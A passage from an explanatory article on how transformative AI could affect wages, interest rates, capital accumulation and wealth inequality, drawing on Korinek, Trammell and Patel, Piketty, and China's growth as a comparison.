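Electricians and nurses' aides do well because AI raises demand for their work but doesn't do it for them. People in a richer economy want more buildings and more care. Displaced office workers can't all retrain at once, so these jobs remain short of workers. Korinek and colleagues assume that in the extreme scenario, laid-off cognitive workers find it much harder to change occupation than they do today.

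The effect of AI on cognitive workers' pay depends on how quickly their wages adjust. The main version assumes that each year closes half of any gap between the actual wage and the wage that would clear the market. If wages adjusted immediately, cognitive pay in the extreme scenario would be 42 percent below the path without AI, but only 2.6 percent of cognitive workers would be unemployed. If wages adjusted very slowly, pay would be 2.8 percent above that path and 24 percent would be unemployed.

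Even the gain in the average wage is uncertain, because it depends on how readily people supply more capital:

| Increase in capital when its rental price rises by 1% | Average wage in the extreme scenario |
|---|---|
| 1% | −9.2% |
| 3% (main version) | +9.7% |
| 6% | +18.3% |
| Unlimited | +30.1% |

The last row shows Caselli and Manning's case, where the interest rate stays constant. Korinek and colleagues admit that 3 percent is more than five years of saving at historical rates would produce. They justify the figure by noting that investors around the world finance computing power, and that companies can build it within a year or two. That is reasonable for data centres, but shortages of chips or electricity could easily make the true figure lower.

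Slower growth wouldn't necessarily protect workers. In one variant, AI spreads only as far as in the substantial scenario, but it mostly replaces workers and creates no new tasks, and capital is scarce. Output is 7.2 percent higher, yet total labour income falls by an amount equal to 4.3 percent of output.

### How far can we trust these scenarios?

Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios. They estimate that in mid-2026 AI could affect 14 percent of human work and that people used it for a tenth of that, or about 1.4 percent of all human work. The extreme scenario requires that share to reach 30 percent by the start of 2030, a 21-fold increase in three and a half years.

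The model's most important omission for wages is robots. The 33.6 percent wage gain outside cognitive work depends on the assumption that machines can't do physical jobs. The model stops at 2030 largely because of this assumption. Growth of 10 percent a year for decades would probably require machines to do much of the physical work too, so these gains could be temporary.

The model also leaves out recessions, financial crises and catastrophes caused by AI. It assumes that everyone in an occupational group earns the same wage, so a programmer who becomes an electrician immediately earns an electrician's full pay. Real career changers often lose income for years, so the model probably understates the harm to individuals. But it also omits much of the feedback from AI to research, which could raise output and wages further.

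According to Anthropic, economists who reviewed a draft disagreed about the range of scenarios. Some doubted that occupations exposed to AI would shrink at all, and some considered the extreme scenario a thought experiment. Others thought the modest scenario understated what the data show.

Anthropic, whose institute published the study, sells AI and has an interest in how the public and governments see it. The company says it wants the transition to benefit workers. Its commercial interest doesn't clearly favour any one scenario, since high growth helps attract investors while high unemployment makes regulation more likely. But the study relies partly on data about the use of Anthropic's own AI, Claude. Korinek is affiliated with the Anthropic Institute, and Restrepo has been on the company's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025, so neither line of research is fully independent of the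 company.

### Britain's long wait for higher wages

Wages have fallen behind output before. The economic historian Robert Allen estimates that British output per worker rose 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose only 12 percent. He calls this Engels' pause, after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of English factory workers in the 1840s. From 1840 to 1900, wages grew faster than output per worker.

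Allen argues that profits took most of the early gains. The new factories and railways needed a lot of capital, and because capital was scarce, its owners earned high returns. They reinvested much of their profit, and once the capital stock had caught up, wages began to rise. This closely resembles the Anthropic scenarios in which the supply of capital responds slowly.

Bouscasse and colleagues put more weight on population growth. As more workers shared the same land, output per worker grew more slowly, so wages would have lagged even if profits had not taken a larger share of income.

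Both forces probably mattered, but they have different implications for automation. If Allen is right, a slump in wages should end once investment catches up, provided production still needs people. *Should We Fear the Robot Revolution?* (Berg, Buffie and Zanna, 2018) finds that real wages in its main model fall at first and eventually rise, but that the recovery can easily take generations.

If population growth was the main cause, machines that replace people could have a similar effect, since each one adds to the workforce that shares the same land and minerals. The effect would be weaker now because natural resources matter less in production. If natural resources have a weight of 5 percent and the machine workforce grows by 7.6 percent a year, as in the example with 2.4 percent wage growth, crowding would reduce wage growth by about 0.4 percentage points.

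### Wages during China's boom

Wages can grow very quickly when output does, as they did in China. In official statistics, average pay at formal urban employers rose from about 600 yuan a year in 1978 to 24,700 in 2007. After inflation, pay grew 7 to 8 percent a year, only slightly slower than output per person.

Real pay grew by only 4 to 5 percent a year until 1997, then by about 13 percent a year over the following decade. These figures leave out many migrants from the countryside, who made up much of the new factory workforce. By most accounts, their pay rose slowly until about 2004, when coastal factories began to report labor shortages.

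Until then, factories could hire more people without raising wages much, because millions of farm workers earned even less. This cheap labor held wages down, as cheap computing power does in Restrepo's model. The supply of farm workers eventually ran low, but firms could keep building machines.

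## What would happen to capital and inequality?

If output per person grew by 10 percent a year, capital would become scarcer relative to output, and savers would probably earn a much higher return. Whether wealth also became more concentrated would depend on who saved and how much work machines took over. If machines did nearly all the work, most income would go to their owners. Without taxes or wider ownership, inequality could then exceed anything on record.

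### Capital would lag behind output

In a steady state, capital and output grow at the same rate, and Solow's equation for capital growth can be rearranged to give

> capital-output ratio = saving rate / (growth rate + depreciation rate)

If people save 25 percent of output and 5 percent of capital wears out each year, the ratio of capital to annual output settles at 25 / (2 + 5) = 3.6 when output grows 2 percent a year, and at 25 / (10 + 5) = 1.7 when it grows 10 percent. About half of the fall would happen within five years of growth speeding up. To keep the ratio at 3.6, people would have to save 54 percent of output.

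After 30 years, the faster economy's capital stock would still be eight times as large, but its output would be 17 times as large, so incomes would have grown faster than the supply of houses, roads and power stations. Rapid progress might lower the ratio of capital to output further by making equipment obsolete sooner. With depreciation of 15 percent a year, the ratio would be 1.

### Why interest rates would probably rise

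Scarce capital earns a high return, so firms would pay more to borrow. Savers would also demand more, because people who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to put money aside. Economists summarise this second effect in the Ramsey rule:

> real interest rate = impatience + (θ × growth of consumption per person)

The real interest rate is the rate after inflation. Impatience is the return people want merely for waiting. θ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer. If θ is 1, someone who consumes twice as much values an extra dollar half as much. With impatience of 1 percent a year, the rule gives:

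| θ | Interest rate at 2% growth | Interest rate at 10% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | 6% |
| 1 | 3% | 11% |
| 2 | 5% | 21% |

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, used a θ of 1 and found that growth of 30 percent would mean an interest rate of 31 percent. They also checked the rule against inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, and found that higher real rates tended to be followed by faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. These long periods overlap, so the evidence is weaker than the number of data points suggests, but forecasts collected from 89 countries show the same pattern.

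The rule has exceptions. If people care mainly about how they compare with their neighbours, growth that raises everyone's income gives them no reason to save less. New products could keep an extra dollar valuable even to the rich. Uncertainty also lowers interest rates, because people save more in case things go badly.

Inequality could also lower the interest rate on safe assets. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes a paper by Caleb Maresca of New York University in which growth rises from 2 to 11 percent and the rate on safe assets falls to nearly zero. Andrews and Farboodi explain that this happens because the gains go to people who own risky assets, while the households whose saving sets the price of safe bonds expect to consume less.

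A jump in interest rates would also shift wealth among people who already have it. If the 30-year real rate rose from 3 to 11 percent, a bond that makes a single inflation-adjusted payment in 30 years would lose 89 percent of its value. Shareholders might gain or lose, because future profits would be larger but investors would discount them more heavily.

### What do investors expect?

In the online post that preceded their paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish pointed out that real interest rates over 30 to 50 years were low. They argued that either investors thought AI that could transform the economy was far off, or markets were badly wrong. The argument applies whether people expect AI to bring prosperity or human extinction, because both expectations give them less reason to save.

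Halperin repeated the argument in March 2026 in the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*. The 30-year real interest rate was then 2.75 percent, the highest in 20 or 25 years but within its historical range. He concluded that investors did not confidently expect growth above 10 percent any time soon, though he thought an expectation of 5 percent growth would be hard to detect.

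The word "confidently" is important. Suppose investors see some chance that consumption will grow by 10 percent a year for the next 30 years, and otherwise expect 2 percent. With θ at 1 and impatience at 1 percent, the 30-year real rate would be:

| Chance of 10% growth | 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% |
| 25% | 3.9% |
| 50% | 5.0% |
| 90% | 8.7% |
| 100% | 11.0% |

The rate rises slowly at first because a bond is worth 11 times as much to investors if growth stays slow, so its price mostly reflects that case. A rate of 2.75 percent is therefore good evidence that investors don't regard 10 percent growth as nearly certain. We can't tell from it whether they put the chance at zero or one in ten, because many other things move interest rates by 0.3 points.

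Recent changes in interest rates are hard to interpret. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) report in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?* that the underlying real rate in the United States has risen by about 1 percentage point since 2020. But their estimates of it fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points in the three-day windows around major AI releases.

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) studied 30 AI release dates and found that long-term yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls came mainly around releases that led forecasters to expect general AI sooner. The simplest model implies that an average release lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or made investors think an extreme outcome such as extinction was less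 likely.

That would be a strange response to good news about AI. Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, doubt that investors were becoming more pessimistic about growth. Faster growth would make the American government's debt easier to repay, so investors who expected it might accept lower yields on government bonds.

Companies' spending suggests higher expectations for growth. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) study Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, which together invested 155 billion dollars in 2022 and 381 billion in 2025, and are estimated to invest 1,090 billion in 2027. If the companies expect at least to break even, they must expect productivity in the AI sector to rise about 2.7-fold, a gain of 170 percent. From share prices, Wachter and Wachter infer a 4 percent chance each year after 2030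 of another jump of that size. Expected growth in the AI sector is then 0.04 × 1.7, or about 7 percent a year, and the whole economy's growth approaches that rate as AI comes to dominate it.

This average is a poor guide to the likely outcome, because a few very lucky paths pull it up and there is a 44 percent chance of no further jump in 20 years. Over a very long period, a typical path would grow by only about 4 percent a year. The uncertainty also explains why the safe interest rate in the model rises by only half a point, while the extra return that investors demand on shares rises by about 3 points. The estimate depends on the companies being right about their investments. If they are building too much, the jump in productivity may never come.

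### Would wealth grow faster than income?

In *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), the French economist Thomas Piketty famously compared the return on capital with the economy's growth rate. If the return is higher, the fortune of a family that spends little of it will grow faster than other people's incomes. Piketty associated this danger with slow growth. Project Syndicate's *Piketty vs. Piketty* describes his contrast between the decades before the First World War, when growth was slow and most wealth was inherited, and those after the Second. By that reasoning, growth of 10 percent a year should make inherited fortunes less important relative to incomes.

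But growth also changes the return on capital. The return before depreciation is capital's share of output divided by the capital-output ratio. With a capital share of one third and the ratios above, the return after depreciation is 4.3 percent when growth is 2 percent, and 15 percent when growth is 10 percent. The gap between the return and growth therefore widens from 2.3 to 5 percentage points.

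Substituting the steady-state ratio into the return gives the general result:

> return − growth = (growth + depreciation) × (capital share / saving rate − 1)

The return on capital is above the growth rate when the capital share exceeds the saving rate, and below it when the saving rate is higher. Faster growth widens the gap in both cases. With saving of 40 percent, the return would be 1.2 percentage points below growth in the slow economy and 2.5 points below it in the fast one.

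This calculation assumes that people go on saving 25 percent of output when the return more than triples. If they raised their saving to 29 percent, the lead would stay at 2.3 points. The Ramsey rule lets saving adjust, and subtracting growth from both sides of it gives

> return − growth = impatience + (θ − 1) × growth

The higher θ is, the less people postpone spending when returns rise. With θ at 1, the return on capital exceeds the growth rate by 1 percentage point however fast the economy grows. With θ at 2, that gap widens from 3 to 11 points as growth rises from 2 to 10 percent a year, and with θ below 1 it shrinks. Fast growth could therefore make the concentration of wealth that Piketty describes much worse, but only if people respond weakly to higher returns.

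### Old fortunes and new income

If people spend all the income from their wealth, that wealth shrinks relative to average income as the economy grows, even when the return is far above the growth rate. Suppose an heir has a fortune worth 100 years of average income and spends the whole return each year. After 30 years, the fortune is worth 55 years of average income if growth is 2 percent a year, and less than six if growth is 10 percent.

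Newcomers would catch up quickly. Someone who inherits nothing, saves a tenth of an average income every year and earns a 15 percent return would have wealth worth about six years of average income after 30 years, slightly more than the heir. In the slow economy, the same saver would have about four years of income, while the heir would have 55.

An heir who instead reinvested everything would see the fortune grow to almost 200 years of average income in the slow economy and almost 380 in the fast one. With ten percent growth, wealthy families that spend freely would quickly lose their relative position, while those that save would greatly strengthen theirs. The second effect could well be more important, because rich people have historically saved a larger share of their income than poor people.

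### When machines replace workers

These calculations assume that capital's share of income stays at one third, which is unlikely if growth comes from machines taking over human work. In the extreme Anthropic scenario, labour's share falls from 60 to 45 percent by 2030. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if natural resources receive 5 percent of income and machines can do everything people do, the capital share rises from 33 to 95 percent.

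*Uneven Growth* (2022), by the economists Benjamin Moll, Lukasz Rachel and Pascual Restrepo, examines how automation affects wealth. Automation makes firms want more capital, which savers supply only at a higher return. Part of the gain therefore goes to people who already own wealth, while wages can stagnate. The higher return also lets large fortunes grow larger relative to others before something breaks them up.

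A simple calculation shows how sensitive inequality is to this. Suppose everyone starts with the same wealth, each fortune grows x percent a year faster than average income, and each year it has a p percent chance of breaking up because of bad investments, careless heirs or division among many children. The chance that a fortune survives long enough to reach W times its original size is W^(−p/x), which implies

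> wealth share of the richest 1 percent = 0.01^(1 − x/p)

With p at 2 percent and x at 1 percent, the richest 1 percent own 10 percent of all wealth. If x rises to 1.6 percent, they own 40 percent. If x reaches 2 percent, their share has no stable level, and wealth keeps concentrating.

Fast growth could in principle leave labour's share of income unchanged. Trammell and Korinek describe an economy in which machines can build other machines without workers, but producing consumer goods still requires labour. If labour's weight in producing those goods is two thirds, consumption grows a third as fast as the stock of machines. For consumption to grow by 10 percent a year, the stock of machines would have to grow by 30 percent a year. They regard this as a special case because it requires the elasticity of substitution between workers and machines in producing consumer goods to be exactly 1.

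### Would the owners of machines end up with everything?

*Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, argues that Piketty was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future. In the past, capital needed workers. When the rich bought more hammers, there were too few workers to use them, so each hammer earned less and each worker earned more. This limited how much the accumulation of capital could increase inequality.

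The evidence mostly supports this account of the past. A review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies found that capital is not a close substitute for labour, at least in the United States. In a further objection to Piketty, mentioned in City Journal, the economist Matthew Rognlie found that the recent rise in capital's share of income was mostly in housing. But if robots can run other robots, each new robot is as useful as the last, so adding more would not lower the return on capital.

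Trammell and Patel use the Gini coefficient to measure how unequal income could become. It is 0 if everyone has the same and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital, and everyone owned the same mix of assets, income would become as unequal as wealth. The highest income Gini on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

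The true figure might be even higher, because rich and poor people own different assets. Robots would make companies more productive, but 42 percent of Americans own no shares. The poorer half of Americans hold about half their wealth in property, and robots would not make an ordinary house more productive. Rich investors also have better access to private firms, whose share of American corporate capital has risen from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent.

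Trammell and Patel also expect fortunes to last longer, because families could use trusts that stop heirs from spending the capital and AI advisers would make fewer mistakes. In the formula above, this would lower p, the yearly chance of a fortune breaking up. If p fell from 2 to 1 percent, fortunes would need to grow only 1 percentage point a year faster than average income for wealth to concentrate without limit.

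Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, replies that a rising capital share need not approach 100 percent. It could stop at 70 or 80 percent once extra machines no longer earned enough to be worth building. Rapid progress makes this more likely because it makes machines obsolete. If machines lose 30 percent of their value each year and savers want a 3 percent return, each additional machine must earn 33 percent of its cost every year, however many already exist.

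That requirement is easier to meet than it sounds, since a robot that costs 30,000 dollars meets it by producing 10,000 dollars' worth of output a year. If growth comes mainly from adding machines, it ends when new machines no longer earn back their cost. Albrecht therefore has good reason to doubt that such growth would last, but weaker reason to expect moderate inequality while it did.

The technology analyst Ben Thompson doubts the scenario for other reasons. According to Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions*, he thinks it is contradictory to imagine that AI could do everything but property laws would never change. He also notes that people found new work when farming no longer required their labor. His point about property is stronger, because a tiny group could keep nearly all wealth for generations only if governments and voters continued to respect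 its claims and the machines continued to comply with them.

### What could ownership, taxes and transfers change?

Suppose, using round numbers for illustration, that the poorer half of the population earns 25 percent of all wages and owns 3 percent of all capital. The table shows their share of income as the capital share rises, and two ways to keep it at its original 17.7 percent. One is a public fund that takes over part of the capital stock and pays everyone an equal dividend. The other is an extra tax on all income, whose revenue the government pays out equally to everyone.

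| Capital share | Poorer half's share of income | Part of all capital the fund must own | Extra income tax needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 17.7% | none | none |
| 60% | 11.8% | 21% | 15% |
| 80% | 7.4% | 27% | 24% |
| 95% | 4.1% | 30% | 30% |

Neither policy would have to take most of the economy's output, though both calculations assume that output stays the same. Without any policy, the poorer half could still gain from growth. If the capital share rose to 80 percent while total income grew by 10 percent a year for 15 years, its income would rise by 75 percent, compared with 35 percent with ordinary growth of 2 percent a year and no change in shares. If the capital share rose to 95 percent with the same 10 percent growth, the poorer half's income would fall slightly.

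Trammell and Patel prefer a steeply progressive tax on capital itself, ideally the same everywhere. Fast growth makes a tax on the return to capital more powerful. In the earlier example, a tax of one third would cut the return from 15 to 10 percent, eliminating its lead over growth. At 2 percent growth, the same tax would only reduce the lead from 2.3 to 0.9 percentage points.

Albrecht objects that workers would end up paying the tax. If savers insist on a certain return after tax, they build fewer machines until the return before tax rises enough to compensate them, which lowers wages. A 1 percent rise in the cost of capital lowers wages by about 0.5 percent when capital's share of income is one third, and by about 4 percent when it is 80 percent. In either case, workers lose about as much as a small tax raises, so giving them the revenue would only replace their lost wages.

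This objection is serious while most people live on wages. But it assumes that saving adjusts fully, which takes years, and owners can't avoid the tax on machines that already exist. When hardly anyone earns a wage, the tax can't fall on wages and reduces growth instead. In a fully automated economy with a capital-output ratio of 1 and depreciation of 5 percent, a fall in saving from 15 to 12 percent of output would cut growth from 10 to 7 percent a year.

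Investors could also avoid a capital tax by investing abroad. Consider someone who starts with equal investments in two countries and puts all new investment in the one with lower taxes. At a return of 5 percent, they would have twice as much capital there as in the other country after about eight years. At 15 percent, it would take three years. Trammell and Patel therefore think a capital tax would need international agreement, which they expect to be very hard to achieve.

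Land and minerals can't move, and taxing them doesn't reduce the supply. They account for at most about 5 percent of income, so Trammell and Patel conclude that taxing them could not limit inequality. The tax could still end poverty. If a country's output per person grew by 10 percent a year and the government paid out 5 percent of it equally, after 31 years everyone would receive as much as today's average output per person. In the United States, that is roughly 90,000 dollars a year, before any other income.

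### How quickly could countries grow apart?

The largest gaps in living standards today are between countries, and most of them opened after 1800. In Maddison's estimates, output per person in the world's richest region was about three times that in the poorest in 1820, 15 times in 1950 and 19 times in 1998. Industrial countries grew year after year while much of the world hardly grew.

Trammell and Patel write that the poorest countries have grown faster on average than the richest for about 75 years. Maddison's figures suggest this is overstated, since Africa fell further behind in the second half of the twentieth century. But the catch-up in Asia, above all in China, was enormous.

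If one country's output per person grows by 10 percent a year and another's by 3 percent, the ratio between them doubles every 10.5 years. It rises sevenfold in 30 years and 27-fold in 50. The ratio between the richest and poorest regions took almost 180 years to rise from 3 to 19, and at these rates the same increase would take 28 years. People in the slower country would still be 2.4 times as rich after 30 years as at the start.

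Such a gap would shift power as well as income. If a country produced a quarter of world output and grew by 10 percent a year while the rest of the world grew by 3 percent, it would produce more than half of world output after 17 years. Trammell and Patel worry that this would make it hard to impose sanctions on a country that attracted capital by refusing to tax it.

Poor countries might copy the new technology, as China copied earlier technologies. But they have usually caught up by combining foreign equipment with cheap labour, which is worth little if machines can do the same work. Trammell and Patel expect countries' relative incomes to stay roughly in proportion to the capital their people own at the start. Foreign investors could still build robot factories in poor countries, and output there could grow quickly, but the profits would go abroad. Local people would gain mainly through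 taxes, rents and cheaper goods.

### Inequality during China's boom

China became much more unequal as it grew. Piketty, Li Yang and Gabriel Zucman estimated in 2019 that the share of income going to the richest tenth of Chinese adults rose from 27 percent in 1978 to 41 percent in 2015. The poorer half's share fell from 27 to 15 percent. Average income rose about ninefold in that time, so the poorer half's income still rose about fivefold, or 4.5 percent a year.

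China's national wealth rose from an estimated 3.5 to 7 times annual income, although the simple formula for capital and growth implies that fast growth should have held the ratio down. Very high saving explains part of the rise, and soaring property prices explain much of the rest. The state also transferred much of its property to private owners, and the public share of national wealth fell from about 70 to 30 percent. Families that bought city apartments cheaply from their employers in the 1990s made large gains, which most people in the countryside missed.

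Income inequality stopped rising in about 2008. In official figures, the Gini coefficient peaked that year at 0.49 and then fell slightly. By then a shortage of factory workers was pushing up migrants' pay.
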